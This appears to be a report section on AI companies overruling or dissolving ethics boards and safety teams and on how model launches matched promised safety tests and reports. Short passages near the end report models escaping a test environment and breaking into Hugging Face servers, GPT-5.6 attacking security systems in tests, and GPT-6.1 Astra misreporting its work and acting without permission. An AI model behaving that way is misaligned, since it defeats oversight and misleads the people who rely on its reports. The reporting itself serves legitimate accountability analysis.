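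## Ethics boards and safety teams that were overruled or dissolved

In most of the cases so far, executives judged for themselves what their company's promises required. Some companies also set up outside boards or specialist teams to question such judgements before the company acted. Their powers ranged from only giving advice, as with Google's external council, to dismissing the chief executive, as with OpenAI's nonprofit board. Companies seldom wrote down what they would do when such a body disagreed with them, so they could usually overrule or close it without breaking a promise.

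### Google's external council

On 26 March 2019 Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) describes the council as a complement to the internal process for applying the AI principles that Google had published the previous June. Google asked the eight members for advice on subjects such as facial recognition and algorithmic bias, but gave them no power over products.

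Within a week of Google announcing an AI ethics council, one appointee had declined to join and Google staff were petitioning against another, according to BloombergQuint's *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry*. The staff objected to Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation think tank, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Google closed the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before it had met. The company promised to find "different ways of getting outside opinions".

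Bryson (2019), a member of the council, wrote in *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC* that it was going to spend a whole day of its first meeting looking for weaknesses in Google's draft facial recognition policy. The staff who opposed James may have had good reasons, but closing the council also cancelled this outside review of a sensitive policy.

Google had never promised to keep the council or follow its advice, so closing it broke no commitment. The promise that replaced the council was so loose that hiring a consultant would satisfy it. Google hired one for Project Nimbus and then disregarded some of the consultant's advice.

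### Axon's ethics board

Axon, which makes Taser weapons and police body cameras, had a more active board, whose dozen members included academics, lawyers, activists and former law enforcement officials. In its first report, in 2019, the board advised that facial recognition was not reliable enough for body cameras, and Axon accepted the advice. Its chief executive, Rick Smith, mentioned technological limitations and said at the time that "current face matching technology raises serious ethical concerns" (quoted in Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams*, 2025). The word "current" left Axon free to reconsider once the technology improved, and EFF, a digital rights group, points out that the company kept researching it.

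Axon did not follow its ethics board's advice on Project ION, a plan to attach a Taser to drones or robots. Members spent more than a year considering a pilot study and voted 8–4 against it in May 2022, according to Policing Project's *ION Takeaways*, a report by members who later resigned. About a week after a gunman attacked a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop the weapon for schools and other places at risk of mass shootings, a use the board had never evaluated.

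Nine of the 12 members resigned on 6 June. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) also objected to Axon's plan to surround potential targets with cameras that could stream to the police in real time. Smith had argued that the drone could save lives and that the public should discuss it. But Axon halted the project as the members left, according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*.

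The members of Axon's ethics board achieved more by resigning publicly than by voting, at least for a while. Their resignations made it harder for Axon to go ahead, but they could resign only once, and doing so ended their access to the company. In 2023 Axon bought a military drone maker (The Markup, 2023). Axon had asked for advice and rejected it, which is different from breaking a promise, but it had also announced a use on which it had not sought advice.

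In December 2025 Axon returned to facial recognition, the subject of the board's first report, when police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing its body cameras with the technology. The Record's *Canadian police department becomes first to trial body cameras* reported that up to 50 officers would wear them until the end of December. According to Sentinel Colorado, the cameras compare faces with a watch list of about 7,000 people. The police and Axon say the system deletes images that do not match. A former chair of the ethics board told the Associated Press that the trial concerned him. Biometric Update reported that, according to Alberta's privacy commissioner, the police had not obtained approval for the trial. In April 2026 Kate Robertson, a researcher quoted in Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026), called it probably the riskiest algorithmic surveillance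 programme she had seen in Canada.

"Reinterpreted" fits this case best. Smith had objected to facial recognition as it was in 2019, and the technology has improved since. But Axon did not say in that statement how accurate it would have to become. The accuracy needed depends heavily on how police use the technology. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different faces once in a million comparisons. Checking one passer-by against 7,000 people then produces a false match about 0.7 per cent of the time, so an officer who passes 1,000 people a day gets about seven false alerts. A published limit on false alerts would have let outsiders judge whether the 2019 objection still applied, though it would not have settled the separate objection that innocent people should not have to pass through a police search at all.

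### The terms DeepMind sought from Google

When Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014 for more than $500 million, DeepMind's founders sought the ban on military use described earlier and an ethics board that would do more than advise. In 2019 The Economist's magazine *1843* reported that the two companies had signed an agreement giving such a board control of any artificial general intelligence (AGI) that DeepMind built. AGI usually means a system that can match people at most intellectual work. Google did not publish the agreement or name the full board.

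DeepMind's founders then tried for several years to make the laboratory more independent of Google. Ten people familiar with the efforts described them to Reuters (republished by bdnews24, 2025). *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) reports that the proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal structure like those used by nonprofit groups. Google ended the talks in April 2021. The Verge reported that a review council staffed mostly by senior Google executives would oversee DeepMind's work. DeepMind replied that it still had "operational autonomy".

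That autonomy depended on Google, which owned and funded the laboratory and employed its founders. DeepMind would therefore have had to enforce the agreement against its owner. The terms were secret, so customers and campaigners could not object to a breach. In August 2026 Demis Hassabis stepped aside as head of the laboratory and became chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports to Google's chief executive, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

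It cannot be determined whether Google broke the terms on the ethics board. The original board may have had power only over AGI, leaving Google free to manage everything else. The founders may also have agreed to changes. It is clearer that the founders did not get the lasting independence they wanted.

### OpenAI's board and the dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI gave its board more power than DeepMind's founders had obtained. A nonprofit controlled the business, and its directors could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. In June 2023 the chief executive, Sam Altman, told a conference that the board could fire him and that this was important.

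On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. One of them, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had collected about 70 pages of internal messages and other material on Altman's conduct. According to a 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #16*, one of the directors' grievances was that Microsoft had released an early ChatGPT in India before finishing a mandatory safety review, and Altman had not mentioned this in many hours of briefings. A director learned of it from an employee after a meeting.

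Within days, Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and staff who wanted to follow him. More than 700 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Sutskever signed too, as Gizmodo noted, although he had voted for the dismissal. Altman returned within five days. Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley lost their board seats. Of the directors who had removed Altman, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

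The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but controlled very little that OpenAI needed to keep working. The employees could leave together, and Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computers, was willing to hire them. Many employees also expected to sell shares in an imminent deal, which would have failed if the company collapsed. If the directors had held out, they might have kept control of OpenAI but lost most of its employees.

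The directors also weakened their own position by giving the public and staff almost no evidence, which left employees to choose between a popular chief executive and a one-sentence accusation. They might have kept more support if they had documented the India episode for staff. Even that might not have been enough, because Microsoft's offer and the share sale would still have favoured Altman.

Staff pressure helped push Google out of Project Maven in 2018. At OpenAI, it restored an executive whom the board had removed partly for withholding information about safety. Employees can therefore make it harder for a company to enforce a commitment or to break one, depending on their loyalties and financial interests.

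The departing directors made an investigation of Altman a condition of leaving. Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, the new directors who oversaw it, had joined after close conversations with Altman. The investigation produced no written report. Altman said that directors who joined later had all received oral briefings, but a person with direct knowledge told The New Yorker that this was false. The board kept its formal power, but its members were now less likely to use it against Altman. OpenAI later restructured, which is the subject of separate lawsuits.

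### Ethics teams at Google, Microsoft and Meta

Specialist staff see more of a company's work than outside directors do, but they answer to its managers. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, left in December 2020 after managers told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the Google employees' names from it. She had set conditions for staying; Google said it had accepted her resignation, while she said it had fired her. In February 2021 Google dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. She had been searching her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

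Google's 2018 principles committed the company to "open inquiry" and to publishing research, but included no rule on who would decide whether a paper met its standards. Google said that Gebru's paper had ignored relevant research, while her supporters thought that managers disliked its conclusions. Even if her supporters were right, the wording was loose enough to accommodate Google's decision, so the departures are better evidence about the team's authority than about whether Google broke its principles.

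Microsoft's ethics and society team, which had about 30 members in 2020, helped product designers apply the company's principles. In October 2022 Microsoft moved most of them elsewhere, leaving seven, and in March 2023 it laid off the rest. A manager had told the team that executives were under great pressure to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules, and said it had increased the number of people doing such work in product teams.

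Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023. It moved most members to work on generative AI products and others to AI infrastructure, and said it would continue to invest in safe development. Meta had not promised to keep a separate team.

### OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company pledged "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date" to the problem over four years. Compute is the processing capacity of specialised chips, which AI researchers need for experiments.

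Less than a year later, six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn, for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024), that OpenAI had never provided anything close to 20 per cent. Managers also routinely turned down the team's requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. Five of the six said the problem worsened after Altman's return, and one said it had existed from the start. Sutskever never went back to work after the crisis, so the team lost its only member with enough influence to argue for its share.

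Four people told Farrow and Marantz that the team received 1 to 2 per cent of OpenAI's compute. A researcher said most of it was on the oldest cluster with the worst chips. The researchers believed that OpenAI was saving better hardware for profitable work, which the company disputes. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. Leike said the promise had been "a pretty effective retention tool".

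#### What the number committed OpenAI to

Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team how to calculate its percentage of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

| Possible reading | Compute due in the first year | Total over four years |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the 2023 capacity, throughout | 20% of B | 80% of B, in capacity-years |
| One fifth in total, spread evenly | 5% of B | 20% of B |
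| One fifth in total, mostly at the end | 1–2% of B | 20% of B |

The New Yorker's figures are shares of OpenAI's total compute, which grew after July 2023. If the total had doubled, 1 to 2 per cent of it would equal 2 to 4 per cent of the July 2023 total. That is too little if OpenAI had to spread the promised compute evenly over time, but enough under the most lenient reading, which would let it provide most of the compute as late as July 2027.

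In July 2024 Senator Schatz's office (2024) released a letter in which senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour its 20 per cent commitment. The company said it would. Altman then wrote, in a post that NDTV reproduced, that the commitment applied to "safety efforts across the entire company". The original announcement gives this reading some support, because OpenAI wrote that it expected "many teams to contribute". But the pledge was for superintelligence alignment, and OpenAI described making current models like ChatGPT safer as separate, additional work. If the company now counts that work towards the 20 per cent, it is departing from the terms of its original pledge.

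The promise therefore counts as "reinterpreted". The reporting is strong evidence that OpenAI did not give the team what its members reasonably expected. OpenAI has not published figures for all its work on superintelligence alignment, so outsiders cannot determine whether it also broke the literal promise. It could have avoided the dispute by promising a named team a set number of chip-hours per quarter and letting an outside accountant check the total.

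#### The 2024 resignations

Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, thanked Leike and said they would put more emphasis on rigorously testing models under development. This is a defensible research strategy, but it differs from the one OpenAI had announced ten months earlier.

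Later that month, Altman said he would lead a new Safety and Security Committee (Morris, 2024, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*). He was the chief executive, so he would have helped review his own decisions. He left the committee in September.

According to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher interviewed in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), nearly half the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left the company by August. Some left for other reasons. Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, joined Anthropic, a rival. Fortune (2024) linked the departures to tension between researchers who put safety first and the more commercial side of the company.

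Former employees had a financial reason to stay silent. OpenAI's exit agreements barred them from criticising the company, and those who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. After journalists revealed the terms, Altman said he had not known about them and that the company had never taken back anyone's shares. OpenAI later told senators that it would not enforce the restriction, except where both sides had agreed not to criticise each other.

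### Later closures and departures at OpenAI

OpenAI broke up its AGI readiness team in October 2024, when the team's head, Miles Brundage, left. It had created a mission alignment team the month before to promote the company's goal of benefiting all humanity, but moved that team's seven members to other jobs in early 2026 (Platformer, *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*). In July 2026 it merged safety with research under a new vice president as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving (Stan, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, 2026). Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, also left that summer, as did Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had been at the company less than a year (Axios, *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, 2026).

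OpenAI's Preparedness team is the most disputed case. It assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI replaced the team's head in July 2024 without announcing it publicly, and his successor left the role in 2025. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July 2026. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

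OpenAI denied the report, telling Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, that the team still existed and had research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement. They all reported to Saachi Jain, the new head of safety. The newspaper had also reported that senior staff in existing teams now handled each subject, so the disagreement is largely about whether that arrangement is still a team. It matters more whether one person still compares the risks across subjects and can recommend delaying a launch. Jain could do so as the leaders' shared manager, but OpenAI has not shown how often she does.

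In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In a letter to the company's safety oversight groups, they urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors into the company and to preserve people's ability to monitor advanced AI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni had been working with other companies on the commitment to preserve that ability. Korbak said it was his job to talk to METR, a nonprofit OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and that managers had objected to how he communicated with it.

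OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It has not said publicly what they shared. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can invite an auditor and still forbid staff to share certain files, as long as staff know what they may not share. If other employees now hesitate to answer an auditor's questions, outside monitoring will be less effective even if OpenAI keeps its promise to allow it.

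### Moving the work into product teams

When companies close a central ethics or safety team, they usually say that its members can do more good working alongside the engineers who build products. The argument has merit. A central reviewer who sees a product a week before launch can suggest little beyond a delay, while someone on the product team can change the design months earlier. A separate team may also give everyone else an excuse to ignore ethics and safety.

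The main objection to embedding ethics staff in product teams is that they usually report to a manager whose success depends on launching the product, so recommending a delay may hurt their own careers. They may also gradually take on other work. If a company moves 30 ethics staff into product teams and each spends a fifth of their time on their old duties, it can truthfully say that it still employs all 30, but it has the equivalent of six people working full-time on ethics.

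Headcount is therefore a poor test of the explanation. A company could publish the hours its staff spend on this work and how many launches they delayed or changed in the two years before and after the move. It would also need to count serious problems found after launch, because fewer delays could mean either better early design or weaker review. Outsiders would also want to know who can overrule a specialist and whether that person must record the reasons. The best comparison would come from a company that moved staff one product at a time, because the products that had not yet changed would show what would have happened without the move. None of the companies discussed here has published such figures.

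| Team | When it closed | What happened to the staff |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, ethics and society | March 2023 | Most had moved in 2022, and Microsoft laid off the last seven |
| Meta, Responsible AI | November 2023 | Most moved to generative AI products |
| OpenAI, superalignment | May 2024 | OpenAI reassigned about 25 people |
| OpenAI, mission alignment | Early 2026 | Seven people moved to other teams |
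| OpenAI, Preparedness | July 2026, but OpenAI denies closing it | Subject leaders report to the head of safety |

### What staff say about their authority

Ali and colleagues conducted semi-structured interviews with 25 people responsible for ethics within companies. The participants said they had to persuade colleagues who were free to refuse. Because they had little authority, raising a problem was personally risky. They could get a reputation for obstructing launches, and the risk was greater for people from marginalised backgrounds. Frequent reorganisations already damaged their working relationships, and moving a central team's members into product groups would probably add to that damage.

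*It's about Power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 115 software practitioners and interviewed 21 about ethical concerns at work, which ranged from simple bugs to military uses. Even relatively powerful engineers often could not resolve their concerns, and workers in precarious positions had more to lose by trying. This helps explain why the 2018 staff protests at Google depended on large numbers, since a company can replace one engineer who objects more easily than 3,000 who sign a letter.

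These studies cannot show how often companies overrule their ethics staff. Few of the people Ali and colleagues approached took part, and frustrated employees may have been more willing to talk, though those with the most serious complaints may have had the strictest confidentiality agreements. Participants were also describing their own defeats, and researchers usually could not check whether a manager had a good reason for rejecting a proposal. Most of the studies in Deng and colleagues' newer review also relied on interviews and have the same limits, and all of them predate the 2026 closures.

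### When a resignation is evidence of a broken promise

A resignation is informative to the extent that it is likelier if the company broke its promise than if it did not. Suppose outsiders think there is a 30 per cent chance that a company has broken a particular promise. Suppose also that a well-placed employee would resign and name that promise in 40 per cent of cases where the company had broken it, and in 5 per cent of cases where it had not. After such a resignation, the chance of a breach rises to

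(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.05) ≈ 77 per cent.

People leave for many reasons, so the probability that an employee resigns with only a general warning might be 20 per cent if there was a breach and 15 per cent if there wasn't. Such a resignation would raise the chance of a breach only from 30 to about 36 per cent. The figures are invented, but real resignations also differ in how strongly they suggest a breach.

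Leike's departure was informative because he led the team, named the shortage of compute and risked angering a company that had power over his shares. Others then confirmed the shortage independently. His departure is strong evidence that the team lacked resources it had expected, and weaker evidence that OpenAI broke the wording of its pledge, since he did not say how the company had calculated the 20 per cent. Kokotajlo's statement that he had lost trust in OpenAI's leaders is weaker still, because he did not tie it to a particular promise.

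According to *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the danger that AI could cause human extinction. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, left and argued that AI laboratories should operate like nuclear plants, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Coxon's concern could apply even to a company that keeps all its promises, and Robinson's proposal is a case for stricter rules, so neither by itself shows that a company broke its existing commitments. Most of the resignations over Pentagon contracts don't show this either, because staff objected to terms their company had openly accepted.

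The three researchers whom OpenAI fired named specific commitments and urged the company to keep them, but they did not show that it had already broken them. The members of Axon's board knew how they had voted and what the company did next, and Axon did not dispute the basic facts. Their resignation showed that Axon had overruled them, which it was entitled to do.

A lack of resignations is poor evidence that a company kept its commitments. Employees may stay because they fear losing shares, a visa or their influence over the next decision, and those who leave may have signed agreements not to explain why. If a departing employee can safely disclose a date, a budget or the text of a refused request, outsiders can check it, whatever her motives for leaving.

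## Model launches compared with promised tests and reports

A product launch usually leaves more public evidence than a staff dispute. The release and any published safety report both have dates, so outsiders can tell whether a report appeared on time. However, they can seldom tell whether the company tested the model properly.

### What companies promised to do before a launch

In May 2024, 16 companies, including Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an AI summit in Seoul. A frontier model is, roughly, one that matches or exceeds the most capable models in existence. PauseAI (2025), a campaign group that wants to halt the development of such models, quotes the main promises, which are to test "before deploying", with input from "independent third-party evaluators" as appropriate, and to provide "public transparency". The commitments set no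 deadline for a report and let companies withhold some sensitive information. The White House pledges of 2023, which also covered testing and reporting, set no deadline either.

Companies usually report their tests in a system card or model card, a document that describes what a model can do, how it behaved in tests and which safeguards apply to it.

Some companies made firmer promises in their safety frameworks. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". For a model that reaches the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier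 AI Safety Policies* lists testing timetables and oversight provisions among the features that such frameworks share, although the details differ.

### Tests skipped, rushed or reported late

When a report is missing, the company may have skipped a test, rushed it, or done it properly but be late in publishing the results. These failures leave different evidence, but critics often treat a missing report as proof that the company did not test its model.

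| Failure | What the public sees | Who can establish it |
|---|---|---|
| The company did not run a promised test | No report, or a report that omits the test | Staff, the outside testers it should have used, or a regulator with access to files |
| The company tested too quickly | A report that may look the same as one based on longer testing | Staff and outside testers who know how much work went into it |
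| The company tested in time but reported late | A launch date and a later publication date | Anyone |

Rushed testing is the hardest to detect from a report. Suppose ten testers each have a 1 per cent chance per day of finding a particular flaw. The chance that all of them miss it is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent, after five days and 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, after 30 days. Either way, if they miss it, the company can truthfully report that its testers found no flaw. But a short test is not necessarily a poor one, because 60 testers working independently for five days would do as well as ten working for 30.

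### Microsoft's Bing chatbot, February 2023

Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot to a limited group of users on 7 February 2023. The chatbot threatened some of them and urged Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, to leave his wife. Microsoft said on 15 February that conversations of 15 or more questions could lead to replies outside the "designed tone", and two days later it limited conversations to five questions.

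In its published principles, Microsoft said that "AI systems should perform reliably and safely", but not how or for how long it would test a chatbot. There is no way to determine whether Microsoft followed them at launch. It had tested the chatbot, but evidently not well enough in long conversations. On the day in March that OpenAI published GPT-4's system card, Microsoft disclosed that the chatbot ran on GPT-4. Bing users had been talking to the model for 35 days by then, but neither company had promised to publish a card sooner.

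The earlier trial in India is a clearer case of missing approval. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint safety board to review releases. In 2024, when The New York Times asked about the trial, Microsoft first denied that the trial had used OpenAI's models. It later confirmed that the trial had used an early version of GPT-4 without the board's prior review. If that review was mandatory, as the accounts of OpenAI's boardroom dispute say, Microsoft breached an internal rule. The public learned of it more than a year later, and only because insiders spoke to reporters.

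### OpenAI's GPT-4o, May 2024

When OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, its safety framework said: "Only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed." The score was OpenAI's rating of the risk that remained after it added safeguards. In July, The Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet the launch date. OpenAI had also sent invitations to the launch party before staff knew whether the model was safe to release. The company replied that it "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

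OpenAI published the GPT-4o system card on 8 August, 87 days after the launch. The card rated the model "medium" overall, and the framework allowed release at that rating. According to the card, testing by more than 100 outside testers began in early March, about ten weeks before the launch, and continued after it until late June. In June OpenAI postponed the model's new voice mode by a month, saying it needed more time to "reach our bar to launch".

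OpenAI followed its framework, according to its published scores. But the framework set no minimum testing time, and the record doesn't show whether one week was enough to make the scores reliable, so the outcome cannot be determined. The complaint also extended beyond GPT-4o. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had only days to test OpenAI's newer models, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the process more efficient. That is plausible, but outsiders can't judge whether those tests made up for the lost time without knowing what they covered.

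### Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025

Google made an "experimental" version of Gemini 2.5 Pro free to the public on 25 March 2025 and promoted it as its most capable model. PauseAI's timeline records that on 3 April Gemini's head of product told TechCrunch there was no model card because Google considered the release experimental. Fortune (2025) reported six days later that the card was still missing, and that Google had apparently broken promises it made to the US government and at the Seoul AI summit.

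| Date in 2025 | Event | Days after public access |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Google opens the experimental version to the public | 0 |
| 16 April | Google publishes a short model card | 22 |
| 28 April | Google adds details of tests for dangerous capabilities | 34 |
| 17 June | Google drops the preview label and makes the model generally available | 84 |
| Late June | Google publishes a longer report | About 90 |

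On 29 August, 60 UK parliamentarians accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" in a letter organised by PauseAI. They asked the company to set a timetable for future safety reports and, as Fortune (2025) reported, to define deployment clearly. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that Gemini 2.5 had undergone "rigorous safety checks", including by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

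The delay counts as "reinterpreted". Google published its first card for the model 22 days after the public could first use it and 62 days before general availability, and it is unclear from the Seoul text which date counts as deployment. The parliamentarians' reading better fits the purpose of testing before deployment, because a free model can do harm whatever the company calls it. Google could fairly say that early releases help it find faults, but that does not explain why it could not publish the results it already had.

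A separate complaint concerns outside testing. According to TIME, Google did not give the UK institute access before the release. Google's statement that the institute had checked the model could still be true if the checks came afterward. The phrase "as appropriate" in the Seoul text left Google free to use other testers or none. Google also promised to disclose how, "if at all", governments took part. For months it would not say whether the institute had, but that promise had no deadline either.

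### OpenAI's GPT-4.1, April 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model, so there won’t be a separate system card" (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025). Two months earlier, OpenAI's update on its summit pledges (2025) had listed "transparent reporting" among the ways the company was advancing safety.

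This also counts as "reinterpreted". The White House and Seoul pledges covered frontier models, and OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, outperformed GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. OpenAI released those models two days after GPT-4.1, with a card that recorded its Safety Advisory Group's review of the results. But a company that defines the frontier by its own strongest model could sell a slightly weaker one to millions of people without a report. GPT-4.1 had new capabilities to report on, since it outperformed some of OpenAI's existing models, particularly at programming.

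In May, OpenAI opened a web page of safety results that included GPT-4.1. OpenAI said the model performed about as well as GPT-4o on its standard safety tests. It had therefore tested the model despite not publishing a system card, but it released the results 30 days after the launch and in less detail than a system card usually contains.

### xAI's missed deadline and Grok 4

At the Seoul summit, xAI promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. It published a draft just in time and said it planned to issue an updated version "within three months". That gave it until 10 May, but the new version appeared on 20 August, 102 days late. This counts as "breached", although "planned" is weaker than an unconditional promise. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out the missed deadline soon after it passed.

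xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, between the missed deadline and the final framework, without a model card. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the omission publicly. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, answered that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. The card appeared on 20 August, 42 days after the launch.

Because the card was missing, some critics suspected that xAI had not tested Grok 4 at all. Hendrycks's answer and the later card make that less likely, but they do not show how much of the testing came before the launch. So it is impossible to tell whether xAI kept its Seoul promise to assess the model before deploying it.

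| Launch | Delay before the safety document | Failure the evidence supports | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing chatbot | 35 days, for the underlying model | Missed problems in long conversations, and no prior board review of the India trial | Cannot be determined for the public principles |
| GPT-4o | 87 days | Possibly rushed testing, and a late report | Cannot be determined |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22 days | Late report | Reinterpreted |
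| GPT-4.1 | No card, but some results after 30 days | Late and limited reporting | Reinterpreted |
| Grok 4 | 42 days | Late report | Cannot be determined for testing. Breached for the framework deadline |

Other companies published on time but said little, a problem that counting days of delay would not reveal. Fortune found Meta's model card for Llama 4 about as brief as Google's first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

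### Delayed and restricted releases

Companies have also delayed launches. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed a model that anyone would be able to download, saying it needed more time for safety tests, and released it in August. OpenAI could not recall the model once people had downloaded it, so the case for extra testing was unusually strong.

Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the US government asked OpenAI in June 2026 to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 over security concerns, with access approved customer by customer. A company that restricts access at a government's request may be following the government's wishes rather than its own framework, so the restriction is not necessarily evidence that it kept a promise.

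#### GPT-6 Astra

The delay of GPT-6 Astra is better evidence because OpenAI tied it to a published threshold. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 18 August 2026, gives two reasons for slowing down: OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and there was preliminary evidence that Astra, which was not involved in the break-in, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model can reach that threshold by finding unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and developing ways to exploit them without human help.

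OpenAI paused some frontier training, including some for Astra, for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it restarted the large run on 28 August, after adding new safety and security requirements. On 1 September it announced that Astra had reached the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It released the model on 3 September.

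OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has the same date as the model's release and includes tests by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an outside evaluation group. OpenAI also published a dated list of later changes to the card. On 22 September, for example, it corrected health results affected by a misconfigured test.

This launch counts as "kept at a cost". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 per cent. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public example of a leading laboratory slowing a model specifically over cybersecurity. OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, kept going. Days before the August announcement, Anthropic had insisted that its safeguards were good enough for it not to slow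 down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI's framework allowed the company to relax safeguards if rivals did, but in this case OpenAI strengthened them.

The verdict still relies heavily on OpenAI's judgement, because the company decided both that Astra was dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards and that the safeguards were sufficient. *Path to Astra* gives OpenAI's conclusion but not who approved it. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework that summer, so an investigator would need the version in force on 3 September. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to address legal requirements, further complicates the check because it overlaps with the older framework but may define catastrophic risk differently.

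After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test to see whether a model facing very hard tasks would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to do so in 56 per cent of runs without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 before it built this test, so even a complete, on-time report on that model would not have included this result.

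### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that researchers had raised concerns during internal tests and that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

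OpenAI did not sell GPT-6.1 Astra, although it was better than earlier models at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. The company therefore went at least several weeks without an upgrade, until GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, and lost whatever it had spent on the unsold model. It has not published an estimate of these losses.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back. Businesses are unlikely to want an agent that misreports its work or exceeds its instructions, and another incident like the one at Hugging Face could have hurt OpenAI as it prepared to go public. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, noted that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. The timing may have made a delay more appealing, but it doesn't explain why researchers objected to the model during testing.

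It is not publicly known who made the decision. Jain explained it, but under the framework the Safety Advisory Group would make a recommendation and OpenAI's leaders would approve or reject it. If the leaders accepted a delay on the group's advice, that would be good evidence that the process works under pressure. If they decided on their own, the case would be stronger evidence about the leaders than about the process.

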